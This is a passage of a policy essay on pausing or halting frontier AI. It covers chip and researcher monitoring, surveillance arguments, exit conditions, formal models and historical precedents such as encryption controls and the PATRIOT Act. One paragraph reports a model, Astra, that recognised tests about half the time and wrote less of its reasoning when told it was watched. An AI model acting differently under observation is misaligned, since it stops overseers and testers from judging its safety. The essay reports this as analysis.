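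The interviews with researchers would have a similar weakness. American and Chinese officials would conduct them, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct, but its presence might also discourage the researcher from revealing a secret state project. The draft therefore also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware might escape attention.

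A bill that passed the US Senate would create a much narrower incentive to inform. It would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill covers illegal exports and does not regulate what researchers may study.

### Why proponents expect monitoring to stay narrow

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that a global limit on AI computation wouldn't need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance". He proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, with a separate limit on how fast a model may run. Because advanced chips come from so few suppliers, he thinks a government could verify the limit with the cooperation of a handful of large companies.

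The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. A government that persuaded these companies to cooperate could count nearly every new AI chip before it was sold.

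Aguirre would then build the limits into the hardware. A chip could block connections to any chip not on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. The authority would receive only technical readings, not anyone's data or models.

This design would protect privacy better than human inspectors could, and ordinary people would hardly notice it. But it would also concentrate power, because an authority that can withhold a licence can shut down a company's models remotely. Howard's objection to licensing applies here too, so someone satisfied that nobody is reading her messages might still worry about who controls the licences.

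Aguirre acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, the system would catch "smaller and smaller clusters (or even individual GPUs)". Better algorithms might also require a lower cap, or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant. His claim that monitoring can stay narrow is therefore strongest for the first years of a limit.

Many people would want the monitoring to stop short of consumer computers. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on chip exports, said that if the chips were only for playing war games on an Xbox, he should have "absolutely no business" deciding who could buy them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He would exempt games consoles because they don't matter in a war. That reason would no longer hold if a console could train a dangerous model.

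Scher and colleagues' moral objection to monitoring home computers is firmer. Their draft instead leaves room to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Under such a rule, nobody would monitor people's computers, but the computers they could buy might be less powerful than manufacturers could have made. People who value privacy may prefer this, though it still restricts everyone to stop a few.

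### The argument for universal surveillance

At the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit in November 2026, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Another panellist, Dan Hendrycks, had called for a pause that covered only the largest training runs, so at first inspectors could probably enforce it by watching large data centres. Hodak's objection is much stronger against a ban that is meant to last for decades or to stop small runs as well.

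Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. This is a reason to prefer their treaty to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show that the treaty's surveillance would stay within its original limits. The same comparison could justify much more surveillance, because almost any system looks better than permanent rule by ten people.

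Nick Bostrom followed this kind of reasoning to its conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or have brought both benefit and harm, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and no government could find them all in time by ordinary policing.

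His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
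3. People's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what would remove the first feature. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and an official steps in if something looks suspicious. He argues that a general ability to survive inventions like the home-made bomb would require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, and that in some cases, as in the lead-time argument, the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention.

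Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason for much stronger policing and global governance, but one that other reasons, including the danger of tyranny, could outweigh. He doesn't recommend building the panopticon. He also says that targeted measures can partly protect against particular dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals wouldn't need their own synthesis machines.

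Monitored data centres that rent out computing power would be a similar measure for AI. Bostrom's argument and Aguirre's are therefore compatible. The case for watching everyone depends on people being able to cause a catastrophe with common materials, but training a frontier model still takes thousands of rare and expensive chips. If that changed, controlling the supply of chips would no longer be enough, and anyone who still insisted on preventing every dangerous training run would have to defend something much closer to the panopticon.

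### How many hidden chips would matter

The number of chips someone would have to hide depends on the size of the forbidden training run. The table gives the number of H100s needed to complete a run in one year at half their maximum speed. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' judgement that officials could fairly easily find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, might or might not find one with 1,000, and would have real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

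| Size of the run | H100s needed for one year | Prospect of finding them at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 32 | Poor |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | 320 | Doubtful |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 3,200 | Fair |
| 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap | 32,000 | Good |

Aguirre can plausibly promise narrow monitoring because his cap is a thousand times higher than the one in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, inspectors would need to find clusters that would fit in a small room. If algorithmic progress continues at a factor of three a year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 32 after a little over six years, and faster chips would shorten that time. A government that wanted to stop people from building such a model would then also have to find clusters that small, even if it had started with Aguirre's cap.

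The concentration of supply matters less once chips have left the factory. In the case with the replica servers, US prosecutors allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in 2025, Exame reports. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that sum would buy about 16,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in around ten weeks. The number of chips was probably smaller, since servers contain other expensive parts. The alleged shipments came before Nvidia introduced its tracking software, so they don't show that tracking would fail, but they illustrate why Scher and colleagues want to locate existing chips as well as count new ones.

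The chip industry could also become less concentrated. China already makes some notable AI chips, and it could expand that production without the companies on which Aguirre's plan relies. Monitoring those chips would then require China to admit inspectors to its factories. If it refused, other governments could try to locate its data centres from their power use, but they couldn't rely on Nvidia or TSMC to tell them how many chips China had.

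Someone might also split a large training run among many small sites. The 3,200 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP would fill 200 sites of 16 chips, each small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring if it stood alone. The draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, however far apart they are, and it would restrict research on training across scattered sites. But inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected, and no site would have the power use or the large building that reveals a data centre.

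Sales records would then become more important. The 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million, which is hard to hide in one order but much easier to hide in 200 orders from different companies. A government worried about this could register every AI chip and sale, a stricter rule that Scher and colleagues considered but left out of their draft. The rule would affect universities and small firms that own only a few chips, but not people with ordinary laptops, as long as those laptops couldn't contribute much to a dangerous training run.

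## What would end a pause or a halt

Deciding when to lift a halt requires an exit condition, meaning a stated finding or event that would end the restriction. Inspectors who could find every AI chip could enforce a halt, but finding the chips wouldn't show when it should end. Without an exit condition, a pause that its supporters call temporary could last as long as a ban. A proponent who wants to limit her argument therefore has to limit how long a restriction lasts as well as how many people it reaches.

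| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who decides | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | The passing of at least six months | Each laboratory | Any laboratory can resume |
| Statement of October 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody in particular | The prohibition stays |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Solutions to the main dangers | The United States and China at first | The halt probably stays, unless one of them leaves |
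| Joint pause by the leading companies | A rival that is about to catch up | The companies | Any company can resume |
| Amodei's plan of September 2026 | Nothing, because the plan sets a pace | Companies at first, then governments | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | A monthly risk of no more than 1% | Outside assessors | Unclear |

### Dates, findings and speeds

*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, describes a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". A six-month limit is easy to check, but it has no connection with danger. The laboratories could have resumed in September 2023 even if researchers had learned nothing by then. The words "at least" leave room for an extension, but an extension would have needed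 its own exit condition. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, people who debated the idea that year couldn't agree on what they meant by a pause or whether it would make things better or worse.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause, of about ten years, built into hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, described the result to Nautilus as "temporary but durable". It would be durable partly because a government that changed its mind would have to wait for factories to make the old kind of chip again. But a ten-year limit is no more closely tied to danger than a six-month one. If researchers made AI safe in the third year, people would lose seven years of benefits, and if they hadn't done so by the tenth,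 training would resume while AI was still dangerous.

The October 2025 statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, instead calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). A government could measure public support with a poll or a referendum. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so support for superintelligence may be hard to win at present.

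A survey could measure scientific consensus too, if somebody first decided whom to ask and how many dissenters to allow. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government could decide, for example, that consensus exists once that share falls below 5%, but then one researcher in twenty could keep the prohibition in place. The researchers could also all be wrong about a system that nobody has built.

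Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty's halt in place until somebody solves the critical problems of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They think this could take decades. They also expect some governments to join for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war. A broad coalition would help the treaty start but make the halt harder to end, because a government that joined to protect jobs would have no reason to lift it when somebody solves alignment.

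The treaty's drafters don't give a number for an acceptable risk. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear and other regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, the risk would have to be below 0.1% before a halt could end. Forecasters can't reliably tell 0.1% from 1% for an event that has never happened, so negotiators could agree on the number and still disagree about whether the risk had fallen below it.

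*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. The companies most worried about alignment would pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasted, and use the time for safety research with their most advanced models. They would release superintelligence just before the rival could. A rival's progress is easier to observe than a model's safety, so this pause would certainly end. However, it would end at the same time whether or not the research had succeeded.

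Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development rather than stopping it in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he wants independent reviewers inside AI companies, then common safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. The slower pace is meant to give risk prevention "time to keep up". The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, but President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. In MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, Ed Zitron, who runs the firm EZ Primary Research, complained that nobody had given "a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means".

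To know whether prevention is keeping up, somebody has to measure both AI's abilities and its safety. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested a rough measure of progress in abilities by publishing its models' perplexity over time, which shows how well they predict text. Nobody has a comparable measure of safety. By early December 2026, when the newsletter appeared, Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should contain, and OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

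The companies may also have the wrong incentives to judge when a slowdown should end. TechCentral.ie's column *The great threat from artificial intelligence is that it could make us* argues that slower development protects established firms from challengers, and that industry rules could create a cartel. If so, those firms might want to slow their rivals down for longer than safety requires. This is a good reason to have somebody outside the industry decide when the slowdown ends, but it doesn't show that the slowdown is unnecessary.

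In the AI Futures Project's version of pacing, outside assessors would limit the existential risk from each company to, for example, 1% a month. A company that reached the limit would have to slow down until safety research had reduced the risk. But Gan calculates that a constant 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year, which is more than Scher and colleagues consider acceptable.

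### Whether anyone could tell that the danger had passed

Proponents of the lead-time argument want governments to act before anyone can observe the danger. Critics can reply that if nobody can observe the danger in advance, nobody can observe its absence either, so a halt that ends only when AI is safe may last forever.

But the lead-time argument allows for intermediate evidence of danger, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers could also gather intermediate evidence of safety, for instance by checking whether methods that controlled one model still control the next.

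Evidence of safety is harder to get than evidence of danger, however. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Testers learn something when a model misbehaves, whether or not it recognised the test, but when it behaves well they can't tell whether it would do the same outside the test. So a test like this can give a government a good reason to start a restriction but can't give it a good reason to end one.

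The objection is strongest against the treaty and the condition of scientific consensus. Both require a judgement about superintelligence, and the halt itself prevents anyone from building a system to study. The objection doesn't apply to the six-month pause or the condition of public support, since neither requires anyone to observe that AI is safe. It applies partly to Amodei's plan and the risk ceiling. An assessor who approves small steps needs to judge only the next model, and today's model is fairly good evidence about one that is slightly more capable. But small steps don't help if danger appears suddenly.

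A government can also set an exit condition that is impossible to meet. In June 2026 the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable and said the model could return once the company fixed a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards. *AI #173* objected that a model good at writing secure code will also be good at finding flaws in code, so no fix could remove the ability to find flaws without also removing the ability to write secure code. Under such a condition, officials can keep the restriction in force indefinitely by insisting on a complete fix, or end it by accepting a partial one.

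A pause is more likely to end if the condition for lifting it is less demanding than proof of safety. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus. He thinks the decision should depend on the benefits and harms of waiting another year. On his figures, a year's wait would add about 0.75 percentage points of risk for people now alive, or 0.1 points for humanity's survival. A government that followed this reasoning would end the pause when it expected another year of safety research to lower the AI risk by less than that.

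The table applies this rule to an AI risk that starts at 10%. The rates of progress are invented.

| Effect of safety research | Cost of a year's delay | Length of the pause | AI risk when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk every year | 0.75 points | 3 years | 1.3% |
| Halves the risk every year | 0.1 points | 6 years | 0.2% |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth every year | 0.75 points | 3 years | 7.3% |
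| Cuts the risk by a tenth every year | 0.1 points | 22 years | 1.0% |
| Has no effect | Either | No pause | 10% |

Every pause in the table ends while some risk remains. The third row shows why many people would reject the rule, because it lets development resume at a risk of 7.3% once waiting no longer reduces the risk enough. The last row is even stranger, because if safety research achieves nothing, the rule lets development go ahead at once with the full 10% risk.

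These results depend on the assumption that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. If waiting achieves nothing and people will build it anyway, they may as well have the benefits sooner. Somebody who thinks humanity could give up superintelligence permanently would see a lack of progress as a reason to give it up. Carlsmith thinks giving it up would be a serious mistake, and that it won't be possible because restrictions will be too leaky to last. A campaigner for a halt who disagrees with him on both points can reject the rule, but she is then defending a permanent ban and should say so.

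Some campaigners think the question of what would end a halt can wait. In *what happens after we stop ai*, a proponent of stopping compares AI to a burning house, whose owner should put out the fire before deciding whether to go on living there. That advice is reasonable for a fire because the owner can see that the house is burning and when the fire is out, but the dispute about AI is partly over whether anyone could tell that it is dangerous or when the danger has passed. Legislators also have to consider duration when they write the law, because a restriction with no end date lasts until a later legislature repeals it.

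### Why approving the next step is harder than stopping

Carlsmith distinguishes stopping AI development ("red-lighting") from approving its next step ("green-lighting"). An authority can stop development by refusing everybody. To approve a step, it has to decide whether one developer's evidence is good enough. He thinks proponents of a halt have neglected approval, and that governments will be less willing to adopt a halt that has no serious plan for it.

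He also doubts that a single long pause is the right model. Leaders change, countries withdraw from agreements, and secret projects improve their methods, so he doesn't expect governments to hold back AI for several decades. If the pause collapses, the race resumes. He prefers achievable standards that apply again at each new level of ability. This requires the authority to allow research on actual AI systems during the pause, because that research could justify ending it.

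Within one country, approval could follow a familiar procedure:

1. A company writes a safety case for its next model.
2. It submits the case, including confidential details of its methods, to a regulator that doesn't build AI itself.
3. The regulator's staff examine the case and keep the details from the company's competitors.
4. If the case meets the standard, the company goes ahead, and other companies can apply in the same way.

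The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them, and several manufacturers still compete. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to ask at least as much of AI companies as governments ask of airlines and nuclear plants, so he is fairly optimistic about this kind of certification within one country.

This kind of review works much less well between rivals. Suppose an American company submits its case to an international body whose staff include Chinese citizens or people who secretly work for China. The American government would expect the company's methods to reach Beijing, and China would expect its own companies' methods to reach Washington. Any leaked method would also help secret projects on either side. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little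 over two years. Leaks would shorten that time, so approving one safe step could shorten the pause on everything else.

Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but then the leading country would give up its lead. They could also refuse to approve anything, in which case the halt would never end. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checks or more neutral evaluators might help, but he doesn't claim to have a solution. The same difficulty would arise under the treaty, because the United States and China would have to approve the first large training run together, when each most wanted to hide its methods from the other.

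One powerful country could instead make the decisions for everybody. This would prevent leaks, but it creates the danger that worries Carlsmith most. A national regulator can approve a model without controlling it. No neutral body approves models internationally, so that power may end up with whoever runs a single joint project, or with a government whose military superiority lets it impose its rules. Carlsmith also fears that democracies might restrain themselves and lose ground to authoritarian states that don't.

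Carlsmith accepts that such drawbacks could come to outweigh the benefits of a particular restraint even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remains. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort now, and notes that unrestrained development could concentrate power too. His concession provides an exit condition that the other proposals lack. A government should lift a halt if enforcing it has become more dangerous than the AI risk it still prevents, even if nobody has solved alignment. Citizens can observe some signs of this danger, such as an enforcement agency that ignores the courts, before they can know whether superintelligence would be safe, though a dangerous agency is unlikely to report itself.

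He suggests splitting oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which a restriction expires unless its members renew it. If renewal needs both countries' consent, either can end the halt by refusing, whereas under a treaty that has no expiry date and needs both countries' consent to end, either can prolong it. Somebody who fears extinction will want the treaty with no expiry date, and somebody who fears a permanent authority will want the sunset clause. A compromise might make renewal easy for the first few years and harder after that, since Carlsmith expects the early years of extra safety research to be the most valuable.

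How long a pause would last also depends on how the time is used. Carlsmith mainly wants to use AI systems to do safety research, because they could work much faster than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in their book that superintelligence would kill everyone, would rather make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. Two supporters of the same pause can therefore disagree by many years about when it should end.

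### Whether a stopped industry would restart

Even a halt with a sensible exit condition might become permanent if the industry collapsed in the meantime. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halted AI industry would stay halted for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he never gets warm again. She argues that if advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it, and later generations can decide for themselves.

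wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, have, takes the opposite view. AI progress depends on cheaper computing, which comes slowly, and on rising investment, which depends on the mood of the market. If a pause broke the momentum of investment, it would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest, and restarting would be difficult. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another critic puts the chance of very long restrictions at between 10% and 50%. By this the critic means legal limits with no predictable expiry date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years longer than an unregulated market would.

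These predictions conflict less than they seem to. A restriction could last for 15 years, as the critics fear, and still end long before the "extremely long time" that Grace has in mind. Falling hardware prices also limit how long a lack of money could hold AI back. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years. If investment fell by 90% and stayed there, the remaining money would buy as much computing as before after about seven years, or after 14 years if investment fell by 99%. Chips might improve more slowly if demand collapsed, so the delay could be longer, but it would probably still end. A pause that let companies keep running and selling existing models would preserve much of that demand.

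The law is a more serious obstacle to restarting than a lack of money. Grace assumes that people who want AI again will be able to have it, but a halt designed to survive changes of leadership is also harder for later voters to end. Some supporters would welcome that. Alexander describes a global pause that he hopes would last decades, and suggests that one possible use of it would be to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Grace's earlier proposal, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, was to avoid machines that might destroy humanity "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous", which is also open-ended because the ambiguity might never go away.

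Much of the disagreement is about how bad a permanent stop would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. For someone who goes further and considers a permanent stop as bad as extinction, the pause raises the chance of disaster from 10% to about 12%. If the chance of permanence is only 5%, the pause lowers the chance of disaster to about 7%. Grace thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, so she would support the pause in both cases. Critics who agree with her about the value of a future without superintelligence need a much higher chance of permanence to make their case.

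### What two formal models imply

Gan uses an economic model to examine whether a government can promise both a limit on danger and an end to the delay. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which produces knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

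Running an existing model carries some risk every month, and developing a more capable one carries further risk with each advance. A pause in development removes the development risk while it lasts, but not the risk from running existing models. Each extra month of a pause therefore adds some danger unless the laboratory also stops running its models or uses the time to make them safer.

The government in the model makes two promises. It will keep the monthly risk under a ceiling close to 1%, and no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the laboratory in about a year. Gan works out whether it can keep both:

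1. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers therefore have to halve the risk about 5.8 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is roughly 57.
3. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes about three months, so the whole task takes at least 17 months.
4. The 18 months of development and 12 months of permitted delay allow 30 months in total.
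5. Since 17 is about 57% of 30, the promises conflict if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

If research were half as productive, meeting the ceiling would take at least 34 months, and the government would have to break one promise. If research were a tenth as productive, it would take more than 14 years. A pause that lasts until AI is safe enough can therefore last for decades, even if everyone involved wants it to end.

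Gan also describes a policy that nearly reaches this theoretical limit. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI at the original speed. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts developing AI a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power to make AI more capable, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the cheapest version of this policy begins with 7.5 months of safety research and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. The cost rises to 13% if the government has to allow for much less productive research.

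The model implies that a government should set the length of a pause by the lowest research productivity it can't rule out. Better evidence about productivity would shorten the pause, so governments have a reason to collect it before they need to stop anything. Without that evidence, they have to choose between limiting the delay and limiting the danger. A pause with a fixed end date, as in the 2023 letter, might end before the danger has passed, while one that lasts until a safety condition is met, as in the treaty, has no known end date. Because the model's figures are judgements, not measurements, it is more useful for explaining this choice than for setting a date.

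Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a different kind of uncertainty, about how people will learn of a technology's dangers. Warnings might come early or late, or encouraging results might come first and mislead everyone. A cautious regulator can apply maximin by choosing the rule whose worst outcome across these possibilities is least bad. According to Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is that rule.

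Their result favours a rule that keeps responding to evidence over a date chosen in advance or a single decisive finding. A regulator would let development speed up as the evidence improved and slow it down as the evidence got worse, so nobody would have to agree on a date for the pause to end. But the best available guarantee may still be a poor one if the worst result is extinction. The regulator also needs accurate evidence. If its evidence came mainly from tests that models could recognise as tests, it might keep allowing faster development as the models became more dangerous.

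## Whether restrictions have grown in practice

Even a carefully written exit condition can fail, because later legislators can change it. Critics who say that an audit will lead to a halt are often predicting what other people will do, and a limiting principle can't refute that prediction. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses the term "slippery slope" for any case where one decision makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. A clear line between the two decisions doesn't prevent this, because other voters, judges and legislators may not stop at it. A proponent of licensing can therefore have a sound reason to stop at licences and still help bring about a halt.

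### How one restriction could lead to another

The first restriction may make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on putting video cameras on street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three fifths want cameras with it. But 30% of the people who like cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails, while one for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. Once the government has paid for the cameras, nobody objects to the cost, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition like this result least, but their votes for cameras helped bring it about.

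A register of AI chips could have the same effect. Officials can enforce a compute cap or a halt much more easily if they already know where the large clusters are. Volokh's main example is gun registration, which would let the police know whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he adds that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it.

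A restriction that people ignore may also create pressure for a stricter one. In another of Volokh's hypothetical votes, changing marijuana law takes 55%. A strictly enforced ban gets only 50%, but a leniently enforced one gets 60% and passes. People then ignore the ban. A fifth of voters would have preferred to keep marijuana legal, but they dislike an ignored law even more, so they now support strict enforcement, which passes with 60%. Repeal gets only 50% and fails. If companies openly evaded a compute cap, legislators who had never wanted the cap might vote to enforce it strictly for the same reason.

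Laws can change attitudes too. Many people reasonably treat a law's existence as evidence that it is justified, especially on complicated subjects where they have no firm view and trust the legislature. AI is complicated, but most Americans already think it is moving too fast, so a new law may not change many minds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who advocated disarming the public and wrote that the real purpose of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public" before confiscation. The federal ban expired in 2004 and Congress never renewed it, so in that case the ban didn't lead to confiscation.

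Small steps may also pass because few people pay attention to them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* argues that journalists rarely cover the sixth step in a series, and that voters often leave minor questions to institutions they trust. But Volokh accepts that splitting a change into small steps can also make it harder to pass. If people oppose every tax increase, raising a rate from 20% to 40% in ten steps means ten political fights instead of one.

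The idea of a ratchet, in which powers taken in an emergency outlast it, comes from the economist Robert Higgs. He writes in an article for Econlib that governments reversed much, but not all, of their wartime growth when the world wars ended. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Hanke and Higgs (2001), in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, add that interest groups use emergencies to get what they already wanted. American farm lobbies had sought subsidies for decades before the Great Depression, obtained them as an emergency measure, and were still receiving them almost 70 years later.

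Each account predicts something that could turn out to be false.

| Mechanism | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Officials use information or equipment from the first measure to impose a wider one | Officials have the information for years and never use it that way |
| Enforcement | People evade the first measure, and the government tightens it | Evasion leads the government to give up |
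| Changed attitudes | Support for wider measures rises after the first law passes | Support rises just as much where no law has passed |
| Small steps | Minor laws meet little opposition and add up to a major one | Each minor law meets strong opposition, or the series stops |
| Ratchet | Emergency powers shrink only partway afterwards | Powers return to their old level, or grow as much without an emergency |

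### Restrictions from earlier decades

In the early 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon, so a company needed a licence to export it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, the government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software, and proposed that all encryption include a way for officials to read private messages. These steps roughly fit the enforcement mechanism, because the technology was spreading despite the controls.

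The government then retreated in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 the president moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which eased the rules for products with key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user obtain the key. Companies could also export some products without key recovery for two years if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it. The government was offering to relax one restriction to obtain another. In 1998 it began to drop the key-recovery requirements, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most users outside "terrorist countries" after a technical review.

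The final rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), opened exports to individuals, companies and other non-government users. They went further than the draft because companies and privacy groups had criticised it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, members of Congress had also introduced bills to promote strong encryption, which the administration opposed. Privacy groups still worried about surveillance, but the controls were now far weaker than in 1990. A government may therefore repeal a restriction because it is hard to enforce, particularly when the restriction costs a large industry money.

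Senator Feinstein's 1995 bill on bomb-making information became narrower before it became law. In 1996 Congress asked the Justice Department to study the question, and the department reported the following year that a law could be constitutional if it applied only to people who intended or knew that someone would use the information to commit a crime. Congress passed a law of that kind in August 1999 and has not since expanded it into a general ban. Constitutional protection of speech probably explains much of this, and it would do less to limit a restriction on AI chips or model weights.

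Rules on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, are a closer parallel to AI because scientists asked for them before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that forbade some experiments in the laboratories it funded and set four levels of physical containment for others. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and stopped the riskier work there for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to private companies.

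None of those bills passed. Cambridge let the experiments resume in 1977 under a local ordinance, the NIH began to relax its guidelines the next year, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. The guidelines still exist but are much weaker. Biologists had kept working under the rules and had found, for instance, that the weakened bacteria they used were very unlikely to survive in the human gut.

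This is good evidence that a precautionary restriction can shrink when the feared danger doesn't appear. It also gives some support to Carlsmith's preference for allowing research during a pause. But biologists could test the actual bacteria, which isn't possible with a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The scientists also had considerable influence over the body that wrote their rules, and many people would object to AI companies having the same influence over their own regulator.

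Surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the usual example on the other side, and a Hoover Institution article calls it a case of the ratchet. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 expanded the government's powers to obtain records and tap telephones. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. That year a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use one of the other two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Few legislators who voted for that power in 2001 can have expected it to be used this way.

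Some of these powers later ended. After Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records in 2013, Congress passed a law in June 2015 to stop it. In March 2020 three surveillance powers lapsed because Congress didn't renew them, including the one the agency had used to collect the phone records. Investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun. A 2008 law lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

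American surveillance powers therefore shrank from their peak but remained wider than before the attacks, as one would expect from a ratchet. Congress used the first sunset deadline to make most of the powers permanent, and three powers expired at a later one. A sunset clause in an AI law would force legislators to vote again, but they might vote for stricter rules if a frightening incident had happened shortly before.

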